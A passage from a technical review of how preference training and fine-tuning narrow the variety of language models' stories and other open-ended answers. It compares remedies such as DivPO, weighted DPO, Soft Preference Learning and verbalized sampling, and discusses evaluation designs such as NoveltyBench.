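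| Study | Model | Material | Share of remaining variety lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Stories | 15% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Stories | 18% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Open-ended requests | 15% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B | Open-ended requests | 13% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Open-ended requests | 33% |
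| Fortier and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B | Open-ended requests | 32% |
| *Narrative Flattening* | Olmo 3 32B | Story continuations (style) | 36% |

In every row, the model's answers became more uniform at DPO, by between an eighth and a little over a third. This suggests that preference training does more than add slightly to an earlier loss of variety. Fortier and colleagues describe the later shifts as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but not for Tülu 3. They are right that answers were already very similar after SFT. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT were also nearly always the ones with the most uniform answers later, so DPO seems to strengthen existing patterns more than it creates new ones.

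### Was the sameness there before post-training?

Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that the habits come from pretraining. On this view, post-training only reveals or strengthens them.

Some of their evidence comes from three base models, none of which had been through post-training. The researchers asked them for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a bare opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is …"), the completions were varied and often messy. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chat assistant might, the answers converged. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

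They also ran a small SFT experiment on the Llama base model, with about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other topics. After this training, the most common metaphor for each of the five topics averaged 39% of answers, although the training data contained none of them. They then added one example per topic and trained again. When the example used the metaphor that was already most common, its average share rose to 69%. When the example used a food metaphor instead (time as a sandwich, hope as ice cream), the model never adopted it.

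The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify a habit but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce a habit, because the model learned the sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies. A safer reading is that an unusual idea needs more repetition than a familiar one. Commercial SFT datasets, with millions of examples, can easily provide that repetition.

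A model's preferred metaphor can also change during post-training. Olmo 3's base model preferred the thief, but every metaphor about time that the paper prints from a post-trained Olmo 3 model uses the river. A base model's preferences also depend heavily on context. After three well-known metaphors as examples, Llama's base model used the river 82% of the time. After three less conventional ones, it used the river 27% of the time, and most of its other answers were spread over 26 different images.

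Metaphors about time are also an extreme case, since the language has a few famous ones. Stories can vary far more, and those from Olmo 3's base model did, with an effective number of 6.9 out of 16. Pretraining probably supplies the list of likely candidates, but post-training may still strongly affect how completely one candidate dominates.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Another way to find the source is to take a habit of the finished model and search the training data for it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this with the stock characters of AI fiction. They generated 20,000 stories by giving "Write a story" and four similar requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, repeating each request 1,000 times per model.

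At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse, which was in 51% of them. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The researchers picked these words because they were common in the stories, so the figure was bound to be high. But it would be far lower for human fiction. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, the 11 words together occur about 82 times per million words. The AI stories average 640 words, and at most about 5% of passages that long from the novels would contain any of the 11 words.

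The words are also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text, including the part a classifier labelled as fiction. They are more common in the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, and their rate rises from stage to stage.

| Stage | Share of stories with one of the 11 words | Number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% | 2,092 of 68,674 |
| DPO | 8.0% | 548 of 6,876 |
| RL | 10.9% | 370 of 3,408 |

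This pattern suggests that preference data had a role. Even a few hundred preferred answers featuring lighthouse keepers could have a large effect if the training algorithm strongly reinforces whichever answers win. But the evidence doesn't establish that the names and settings came from preference data, although *Narrative Flattening* cites the work as having traced them there.

Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each DPO pair, but DPO learns from the difference between the accepted answer and the rejected one. Their 8.0% therefore doesn't show whether the pairs push the model towards lighthouses. Suppose 80 of 1,000 accepted stories contain one of the words. If 20 of the rejected stories do too, DPO pushes the model towards lighthouses. If 80 do, the pairs don't push it either way on average, and if 120 do, they push it away.

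The RL figure of 10.9% is even harder to interpret. In RL the model learns from answers it writes itself, so stories already in the data can only be part of a prompt or a reference answer. The paper's breakdown by source also suggests that nearly all the RL stories come from two collections of similar size, with rates of 20.4% and 1.9%. The overall figure would then reflect one unusual collection rather than RL data in general.

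About 70% of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, even though the rate is lower there. The lower rate may be due more to who wrote the stories than to the training stage. Most of the SFT stories derive from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the later data may contain more writing by newer models that already tended to use the name Elias.

The prompts also differ. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, and someone who asks for a story about a cartoon character won't get one about a lighthouse keeper. The 88.3% should be compared with the rate among training prompts that leave everything open, which could be much higher than the overall 3.8%.

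Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content and so leaves them with the blandest stories. Avoidance would have to be extreme to explain the change by itself. If a model dropped nine in ten of the stories without these words, the share of stories containing them would rise from 3.8% to only 28%. To reach 88%, the model would have to drop all but about one in 190 of the stories without them.

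The researchers didn't retrain a model, and they sampled only a finished version of Olmo 3. Two checks that need little compute would strengthen or weaken the case considerably. One is to ask the released SFT and DPO versions to "write a story" 1,000 times each and see at which stage lighthouses start to appear. The other is to count the words in the rejected answers. A third check, which needs more compute, is to repeat the DPO stage without the 548 accepted stories. If the resulting model still writes about Elias, those stories weren't the cause.

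### Changing only the judgments

All of this evidence compares stages that differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of preference judgments, a developer would have to change only the judgments.

The experiment starts from one SFT model, which writes two stories for each of a few thousand prompts. Every version of the training uses the same pairs, algorithm, β and number of steps. The versions differ only in which story in each pair is labeled the winner.

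| Source of the labels | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | What training on these pairs does when the labels carry no preference |
| General readers choosing between the two stories | Whether readers' votes narrow the model more than coin flips do |
| Similar readers rating each story separately, with the higher rating winning | Whether the pairwise format matters |
| Expert writers choosing between the two stories | Whether the judges' tastes matter |
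| An AI judge choosing between the two stories | Whether AI labels can stand in for human ones |

The experiment needs the coin flips as a control because DPO can shift probability to text outside the compared pair, so a model might become more uniform even when the labels are random. If training on readers' votes and training on coin flips reduce variety equally, the votes aren't the cause. If the votes reduce it more, but pairwise choices and separate ratings give the same result, the pairwise format isn't the cause, and the developer should examine the readers' tastes and the strength of the optimisation.

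Some ratings will tie, and the developer should drop the tied pairs from every version so that all versions train on the same stories. Consistent labels will move the model further from its starting point than random ones, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints from each run and compare them at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of steps.

Running the whole experiment from two SFT models, one trained on stories by humans and one on stories by a chat model, would show whether DPO removes more variety when the SFT model's output is more varied to begin with. The Olmo 3 results suggest that it might, but the SFT and DPO data changed together in those results.

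Each version needs several training runs, because two runs with identical data can produce models that repeat different plots. Suppose the effective number of plots has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, and the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts. With five runs of each version and 100 test prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.17. A real difference of half a plot would then be nearly three times the standard error.

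Expert votes would be the main expense. At the rate Chakrabarty's team paid its writers, $75 per ten comparisons, 2,000 pairs would cost $15,000. Coin flips are free, so a developer with a small budget can start by comparing them with human votes it already has.

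## Changing training and prompting to keep variety

A developer who knows where a model loses variety can choose a remedy that acts there. Some remedies change the preference pairs, the loss function or the reward, while others change the training data or only the prompt. Most reduce quality somewhat. Researchers usually measure this drop with a reward model, so even a small reported drop needs checking with human readers.

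### Choosing different pairs

A developer with a reward model can build DPO pairs automatically by having the language model write several answers to a prompt and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the pair is chosen. Its method, DivPO, takes the most distinctive of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the least distinctive of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

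Suppose the model writes five bear stories. Distinctiveness here is the average −log probability per token, so a higher number means a less predictable text.

| Story | Reward | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A. The bear befriends a seal, told well | 9 | 1.8 |
| B. The bear befriends a crab, told well | 8 | 2.1 |
| C. The bear opens an ice-cream stall | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| D. The bear befriends a seal, told clumsily | 3 | 1.6 |
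| E. The bear sues the sea, and the text breaks off | 1 | 3.4 |

The developer sets a threshold, ρ, as a percentage of the range of rewards. The range here is 8, so ρ = 25% allows a margin of 2 points. Stories A, B and C are within 2 points of the top, and D and E are within 2 points of the bottom. DivPO therefore rewards C, an odd story, and penalises D, a seal story, whereas the usual method rewards A, a seal story, and penalises E, an odd one.

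In exchange, the model doesn't learn from this prompt that A is better than C, or that E is broken. A larger ρ puts more stories in each group, which usually gives more variety but a larger loss of quality. At ρ = 0, the method reduces to pairing the best story with the worst.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked for random personas, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The researchers then trained it online, rebuilding the preference pairs from its latest outputs. After ordinary DPO, the number of different values for each of the three attributes averaged 8.5% of the number of valid personas. After DivPO, it averaged 54.1%. The abstract calls this a 45.6% improvement, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, which is a more than sixfold increase.

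The evidence on fiction is weaker. The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", but this was measured on lists of five keywords for a story with a given title. The quality score was 6.4% lower than with DPO. The researchers then had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list. With ρ = 30%, sets of 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO keywords, and the quality score was 2.3% lower.

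The DivPO model supplied only the ideas for the stories and did not write them. The quality scores came from ArmoRM, the general-purpose reward model that had also selected the keyword pairs. A model can learn to get high scores from ArmoRM without producing writing that readers like.

### Keeping short stories from winning

Selecting for distinctiveness can unintentionally favor shorter texts. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied DivPO's selection method to five-sentence stories and found that the preferred stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Their diversity measure (entropy) and ArmoRM both tended to score shorter texts higher. A model trained on those pairs could learn to write shorter stories rather than more varied ones.

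Ranking stories by total probability instead of the average per token can create the opposite bias, since it tends to pick long stories as distinctive.

Deshpande and colleagues built their own pairs in two steps. The model wrote a story containing three given words, then rewrote it under instructions to avoid its usual repeated phrases. The rewrite became the winner and the original became the loser, but only if the pair met four conditions:

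- The rewrite scored at least as high on quality as the median original.
- It scored higher on quality than its own original.
- It scored higher on diversity than its own original.
- The two lengths differed by no more than five words.

From 200,000 candidate pairs, the researchers kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in diversity. In these pairs, length differed by only 1.4 words on average.

Training on these pairs had mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the quality score for stories fell by about 3%, from 0.1451 to 0.1405. (The paper's text describes a rise, but its table shows a fall.) With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the score rose by 2%. The main diversity score for stories rose by less than 1% for both models. It measures how far apart in meaning the words within a single story are, so a model that told the same wide-ranging story every time could score well.

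The persona task is a better test of repetition. Among 100 personas from the Llama model, the share of distinct cities rose from 33% to 42% and the share of distinct occupations from 41% to 49%. For Olmo 2, occupations became more varied but cities less so.

The trained models also wrote longer stories than before, even though the pairs were matched for length. A developer should compare winners with losers before training, and old outputs with new ones afterwards.

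### Giving unusual winners more weight

DivPO discards most of the stories it generates. A developer with a fixed collection of human stories may prefer to keep them all and make the unusual winners count for more. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, do this by multiplying the DPO loss for each pair by a weight, δ, that depends on the winner:

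loss = −δ × log σ(β × [log-ratio of the winner − log-ratio of the loser])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. An answer's log-ratio is log(π/π_ref), as in ordinary DPO. The weight comes from the winner's average embedding distance to the other stories for the same prompt. The researchers rescale these distances so that the smallest is 0 and their sum is the number of stories.

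Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each and multiplying by 10 gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. A pair won by the most unusual story counts three times as much as in ordinary DPO, and a pair won by either of the two most typical stories doesn't count.

The same weight works in odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which starts from a base model and needs no reference model. Its loss has one term that trains the model to imitate the winner and another that raises the winner's odds relative to the loser's. Chung and colleagues multiply both terms by δ.

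Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories by Reddit users, using upvotes to determine which stories were preferred. Each model then wrote four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. The best model, a Llama trained with weighted DPO, wrote stories that were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones, and its quality score was only slightly below GPT-4o's. However, that score came from a reward model trained on upvotes, which scored the human stories lower than those by commercial chat models.

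People also judged some of the stories. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four without knowing which model had written them.

| Weighted DPO compared with | Had the best story | Was more varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO could be chance. The judges read summaries, so they could compare plots but not prose, and nobody asked them whether the stories followed the prompt. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote four stories about a nervous new leader. The weighted model's four included one about a young bear prince, which fits the prompt, and one about a child who meets spirits while diving, which may not.

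Ordinary DPO on this data also produced more varied stories than any commercial model tested. Chung and colleagues suggest that the range of human stories for each prompt may be the reason. If so, a developer may gain more from collecting such stories than from changing the loss.

The weighting needs several stories per prompt. With only two, each is equally far from the other, so the weights can't distinguish them. With at most four, quality dropped, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the extra variety. In the same tests, DivPO was usually a little more varied than ordinary DPO and less varied than the weighted version, though its quality scores tended to be slightly higher.

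### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

The KL penalty does two jobs with one setting. It keeps the model's output spread out, and it keeps that output close to what the reference model would write. Soft Preference Learning, the method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gives each job its own setting. It maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

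H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model writes things that the reference model finds improbable. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so setting α equal to β gives back standard RLHF. The ideal solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x,y)/α)

A small β now reduces the reference model's influence without exaggerating the votes, because α alone divides the reward.

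This helps with the case where readers prefer the ice-cream plot 60–40 but the reference model writes the seal plot nine times as often.

| Objective | Share of ice-cream stories |
|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 14% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 87% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 55% |

The last row is close to the readers' 60%, which neither standard setting approaches.

The method works with ordinary preference pairs. Rearranging the solution as DPO does gives a reward of α log π − β log π_ref, plus a term that cancels. The loss differs from DPO's only in using different multipliers for the two log-probabilities.

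The ratio α/β can't be very large in practice. The solution is the standard one with every probability raised to the power β/α, which works like a temperature applied to whole answers. A ratio of 10 would make nonsense much more likely, and setting β to 0 gives the pure entropy reward that produced gibberish in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

The presentation of Soft Preference Learning uses a ratio of 2 and compares the method with raising the temperature of a DPO model. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began producing fragments of computer code, while the model trained with Soft Preference Learning stayed coherent. It named the doctor Alanna instead of the usual Amelia, but she was still breaking bad news to a sick parent. The presentation also reports that Soft Preference Learning balanced variety and quality better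 than DPO did with several sampling methods. A developer should still check separately whether the plots vary, because changing a character's name is much easier than changing the story.

### Rewarding variety during reinforcement learning

MARA aims to protect variety during reinforcement learning by raising the rewards of good but rare answers. PPR-GDE, a method from Cao and colleagues, instead keeps the pairwise reward and adds a second reward for answers that differ from the rest of their group.

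For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm pairs them at random. An AI judge compares each pair, and the algorithm drops ties. The winner gets a positive reward, which is smaller if the answer is longer than other winners, and the loser gets a negative one.

The algorithm then measures how far each answer's embedding is from the average of its subgroup. It rescales these distances so that the most typical answer gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. If the distances are nearly equal, everyone gets 0, which prevents the rescaling from magnifying trivial differences. The total is

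pairwise reward + λ × diversity reward

where λ sets how much variety matters. After that, training proceeds as in GRPO.

Cao and colleagues tested this on role-playing, where the model answers as a given character. They counted clusters of similar answers to the same prompt. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with style scores from an automatic judge.

| Training | Clusters | Consistency with the character's style |
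|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting chat model | 3.28 | 4.04 |
| PPO, separate scores | 1.54 | 4.71 |
| GRPO, separate scores | 1.98 | 4.88 |
| Pairwise reward only | 1.84 | 4.97 |
| Pairwise and diversity rewards | 2.27 | 4.99 |
| Separate scores and diversity reward | 7.67 | 4.22 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used.

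The diversity reward raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27 without hurting the character's style, but it recovered only about 30% of the clusters that pairwise training had removed. Basic answer quality fell from 2.81 to 2.60. Averaged over three model sizes, the full method produced about 30% more clusters than GRPO, but it produced fewer than the starting model at every size.

In this experiment, optimising hard for any quality reward, rather than the pairwise format, seems to have caused most of the loss of variety. Variety fell by 40–53% whichever way the judge gave its verdict. Without a diversity reward, pairwise training left 1.84 clusters, between the results of the two methods that scored answers separately.

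In the last row of the table, replacing pairwise comparison with separate scores raised the number of clusters to 7.67. This is weak evidence against pairwise comparison, because that version also kept the diversity reward, which appears to have overwhelmed the quality reward. Its answers were more than twice as varied as the starting model's, but they stayed in character much less well than those of the two pairwise versions. Cao and colleagues interpret the result the same way, and credit the pairwise reward with keeping the search for variety under control.

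The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the format, because the pairwise version also dropped ties and rewarded shorter winners. The judge was an AI model, and the largest model had only 3 billion parameters. Human votes on stories could give different results, but a developer who replaces pairs with scores out of ten has little reason to expect the variety to return.

In fiction, the diversity reward can also favor stories that are far from the average because they ignored the prompt, rather than because they are original. Giving the reward only to stories that pass a quality threshold, as MARA does, should reduce this problem.

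### Training on a wider range of stories

If the loss of variety begins during SFT, the remedy may be more and better examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether SFT can bring a model's variety to the level of the people it imitates. Its measure is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a higher one means the model is too uniform, and a lower one means it is too varied.

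Four small chat models answered questions from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the ideal on every survey. Smaller datasets could do harm, and the ratio for the model that began closest to the ideal rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

On programming problems, where variety was measured by how similar the programs were in structure, two models started out less varied than humans and two more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. SFT can therefore increase or reduce variety, depending on the model, the examples and how many there are.

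The study also proves that the two matching chances can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This limit is useful for a survey question with five options but almost useless for stories. Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so the limit rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1 nat. A 300-token story would pass that point with a divergence of just 0.0034 nats per token.

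After SFT on Reddit stories, Chung and colleagues' models wrote more varied fiction than the commercial chat models but less varied fiction than the human writers. The fine-tuned models also scored lowest on quality in the test. A model that imitates a wide range of writers also imitates the weaker ones, so a developer should filter the training stories for quality and then check that the filter hasn't removed the unusual ones.

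In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to train a model on narrow examples without making its writing equally narrow. They split writing into two steps, choosing a subject and then writing about it, and let post-training change only the second.

During pretraining, short tags before each passage give details such as its topic, location and characters, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. SFT examples also have tags, but the training ignores the model's errors on them. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for given tags, while the way it chooses tags stays roughly the same. When someone requests a story, the model first writes tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" and then a story to match.

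The researchers pretrained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters this way and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled eight features of each story, and the researchers used the average entropy of the labels to measure variety.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
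| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

General ability barely declined. The largest model averaged 62.3% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. Its stories were also more varied than those of the ordinary SFT model at a similar level of judged quality.

A further experiment helps explain why ordinary SFT narrows a model. Springer and colleagues trained on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied sets wrote about more varied topics. With tags, the variety of the training set made much less difference.

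The tags have to be present from pretraining. Adding them only at SFT gave little more variety than ordinary SFT, so the method is of little use to someone who downloads a finished base model. The researchers also did not test preference training, which could narrow the choice of tags again unless the developer excludes the tags from that loss too.

### Asking for several answers at once

A developer who can't retrain the model can still change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The paper's explanation is that a model asked for one joke gives a famous one because that is the most typical answer, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes. The model writes the probabilities itself, and they may not match how often it would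 give each answer.

The researchers tried this on closed and open models, collecting 30 poems, stories or jokes for each prompt. The table shows the average embedding distance as a percentage, followed by people's average similarity rating, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Distance: one at a time | Distance: list of five | Distance: five with probabilities | People: one at a time | People: list of five | People: five with probabilities |
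|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The method multiplied the distance by 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time, but much of that gain came from asking for a list. Adding the probabilities increased the distance by a further 6% for jokes, 17% for stories and 20% for poems. The human ratings give stronger evidence that the probabilities help. For stories, people saw almost no benefit from a plain list and a modest one from the full method.

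The prompt can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety. Quality fell somewhat with both the plain list and the basic version of the method, though less for larger models. Asking larger models to reason first prevented the drop.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in asking a model for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does. Its measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for that number of answers. On 92 open-ended requests with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when told to list all the answers it could, and 7.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% and 9.1% with the same two prompts.

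The wording around the request may explain part of GPT-4o's difference. Without the probabilities, the verbalized sampling prompt still scored 7.3%, so including them did not affect its score. Adding them to the list-everything prompt lowered its score to 8.7%.

*Verbalized Sampling* collected lists of five and measured the average distance between answers, while Liu and colleagues asked for one long list and counted distinct good answers. A model can avoid repeating what is already on a long list, but separate lists of five can repeat one another. Liu and colleagues also requested mostly short answers, so people's ratings of the stories remain a reason to try asking for probabilities. In both papers, asking for several answers together worked better than asking for one repeatedly.

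Liu and colleagues found that when they asked for a long list of answers in one reply, the average answer from a randomly chosen model was about two-thirds shorter than when they asked for one at a time. Quality also declined as the list went on. It is therefore better to ask for ten one-sentence premises, pick one at random and request the full story separately than to ask for twenty complete bear stories in one reply. The random choice matters because always picking the premise with the highest reward would bring back the favourite plot.

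Prompting probably won't restore all the variety that training removed. Springer and colleagues tried asking Qwen and Llama chat models of various sizes to brainstorm first, and also tried requesting several stories together. With either method, the stories were less varied than the base models'. Embedding distance can increase because of changes in wording alone, as may have happened in Schaeffer and colleagues' test of prompts, so researchers should label each story's plot before concluding that a prompt has restored variety.

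Another option is to choose among several models for each request. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models and found that different models gave the best set of answers to different requests. On requests from real users, always using the best overall model gave a coverage of 23.8%, while a perfect choice for every request would have given 33.0%. A small classifier trained to make that choice reached 26.3%, but answering each request took two to three times as long, mostly because the classifier often chose larger models.

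### Which remedy to try

The right starting point depends mainly on what the developer can change.

| Situation | Try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| No access to training | Request several premises together, pick one at random, then request the story | An extra request, and weaker premises late in a long list |
| Access to several models | Choose a model for each request | Slower replies and a classifier to train |
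| A reward model and many sampled answers per prompt | DivPO, with winners and losers matched for length | The reward model decides what counts as good |
| A fixed set with more than four human stories per prompt | DPO weighted towards unusual winners | Stories may drift from the prompt |
| Only one pair per prompt | Soft Preference Learning, with α/β no higher than about 2 at first | Incoherent text if the ratio is too high |
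| Online reinforcement learning | A diversity reward for stories that pass a quality threshold | Lower basic quality if λ is too large |
| Variety already lost at SFT | More human stories per prompt, filtered for quality | Collecting them, and a possible loss of polish |
| Control over pretraining | Tags in pretraining and SFT | Tagging the whole corpus, with no test yet after preference training |

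## Designing evaluations for tasks with many good answers

After changing a model to keep its outputs varied, a developer needs to know whether users are better off. In the usual test, readers compare one story from each model and vote for the one they prefer. These votes can rank the more useful model lower, even when every reader pays full attention and votes honestly.

### When the winning model is less useful

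In the earlier example, 40% of readers like the experimental bear story best, 40% the sentimental one and 20% the familiar one, which both larger groups put second. One model always writes the familiar story, and another writes all three equally often.

Suppose each reader compares a story from a repetitive model, which always writes the same familiar story, with one from a varied model, which writes that story a third of the time. When both models write the familiar story, they split the votes evenly. Otherwise, the familiar story gets 60% of the votes. The repetitive model therefore wins (50 + 60 + 60)/3, or about 57%, of all votes. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 47 points, slightly more than the gap between first and 15th place in its creative-writing ranking of November 2026.

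If each reader requests three stories, the varied model writes a given reader's favourite at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The repetitive model gives only 20% of readers their favourite, however many times they ask.

How much that matters depends on how readers feel about their second choice. The table shows average satisfaction if each reader keeps the best story they receive. Readers give their favourite 10 and their last choice 0, and fans of the familiar story give each of the others 5.

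| Stories requested | Repetitive model, second choice worth 6 | Varied model, second choice worth 6 | Repetitive model, second choice worth 3 | Varied model, second choice worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 8.0 |

The repetitive model wins 57% of the votes whether or not readers quite like their second choice. If they do, it is better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who asks twice. If they don't, it is worse even for someone who asks once.

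The result reverses if readers instead see three stories from each model and pick the set containing the story they would most like to keep. The varied model then wins about 74% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

### Six designs compared

Evaluators have several alternatives to a single vote between two stories. They can judge sets of stories, score stories against a rubric (a list of criteria), ask a panel of experts, measure what an editor changes, or rank models separately for each audience.

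| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between single stories | Which story readers prefer | Two stories to read per vote | Repetition |
| Judgment of sets | How useful or varied several stories are together | Six or more stories to read per judgment | Details of prose, if readers skim |
| Rubric | Named qualities, one at a time | Writing and testing the criteria | Qualities that nobody listed |
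| Expert panel | Quality according to trained readers | Expert time | Other readers' tastes |
| Expert edits | Which passages fail, and how | The most time per story | Sameness across stories |
| Separate rankings | Which model suits each audience | Many votes from each reader | The value of variety to one reader |

### Judging several outputs together

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many useful alternatives a model offers when given the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, and collected ten separate answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

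GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Small models often gave more. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model gave 5.7 and the 27-billion-parameter model gave 3.0. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but evaluators can still use the method.

One prompt in the paper was a request to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Of the five GPT-4o answers the paper prints, three were Silver Mist or Silvermist, and the others were Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. A name like Greg is more novel, but someone naming a horse might still want one like Silvermist.

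*NoveltyBench* therefore has a second score that includes quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

utility = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × vᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and vᵢ is the quality of answer i, from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. The researchers set p at 0.8. A model that writes the same perfect story ten times scores 2.2, and a model that writes ten different stories of quality 5 scores 5. At p = 0.5 they tie. The choice of p can therefore decide which model scores higher, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much variety users want. A developer could estimate p from how often its own users ask for another version.

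The count of different answers also depends on a classifier, which the team trained on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves. It agreed with people on 79% of another 100 pairs, according to the main text (an appendix gives 71%). The program compares each new answer with one answer from every group it has formed. If the classifier wrongly separated matching answers a fifth of the time, at random, a model that repeated one plot ten times would score about 2.0, the same as Claude 3 Opus. The classifier probably makes fewer mistakes on nearly identical texts, but someone should read the answers behind any low score.

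Variety also depends on how people ask. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. Testing in separate conversations shows what eight users would get if each asked once, and testing within one conversation shows what a single user would get by asking repeatedly.

### When variety comes from bad stories

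Counting different answers doesn't measure their quality, so ten strings of random words would get a perfect score. *NoveltyBench* reports a less extreme case. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility score was 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3.

Adding up the quality of a model's different answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' diversity coverage score works this way, and on requests from real users it ranked a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters above every other single model. That model's answers averaged 3.0 for quality, compared with 3.7 for a model chosen at random, but it won because about 43 of its 50 answers were different. Someone who wants one good story would rather have fewer, better answers.

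In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) had three people rate each set of five stories from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity, across 30 prompts. The researchers trained one of the models themselves using weighted DPO, a method from Chung and colleagues. DQO is another method for combining diversity and quality, and DivLM is the researchers' own method.

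| Training method | Embedding distance | Share of complete stories | Quality, rated by people | Diversity, rated by people |
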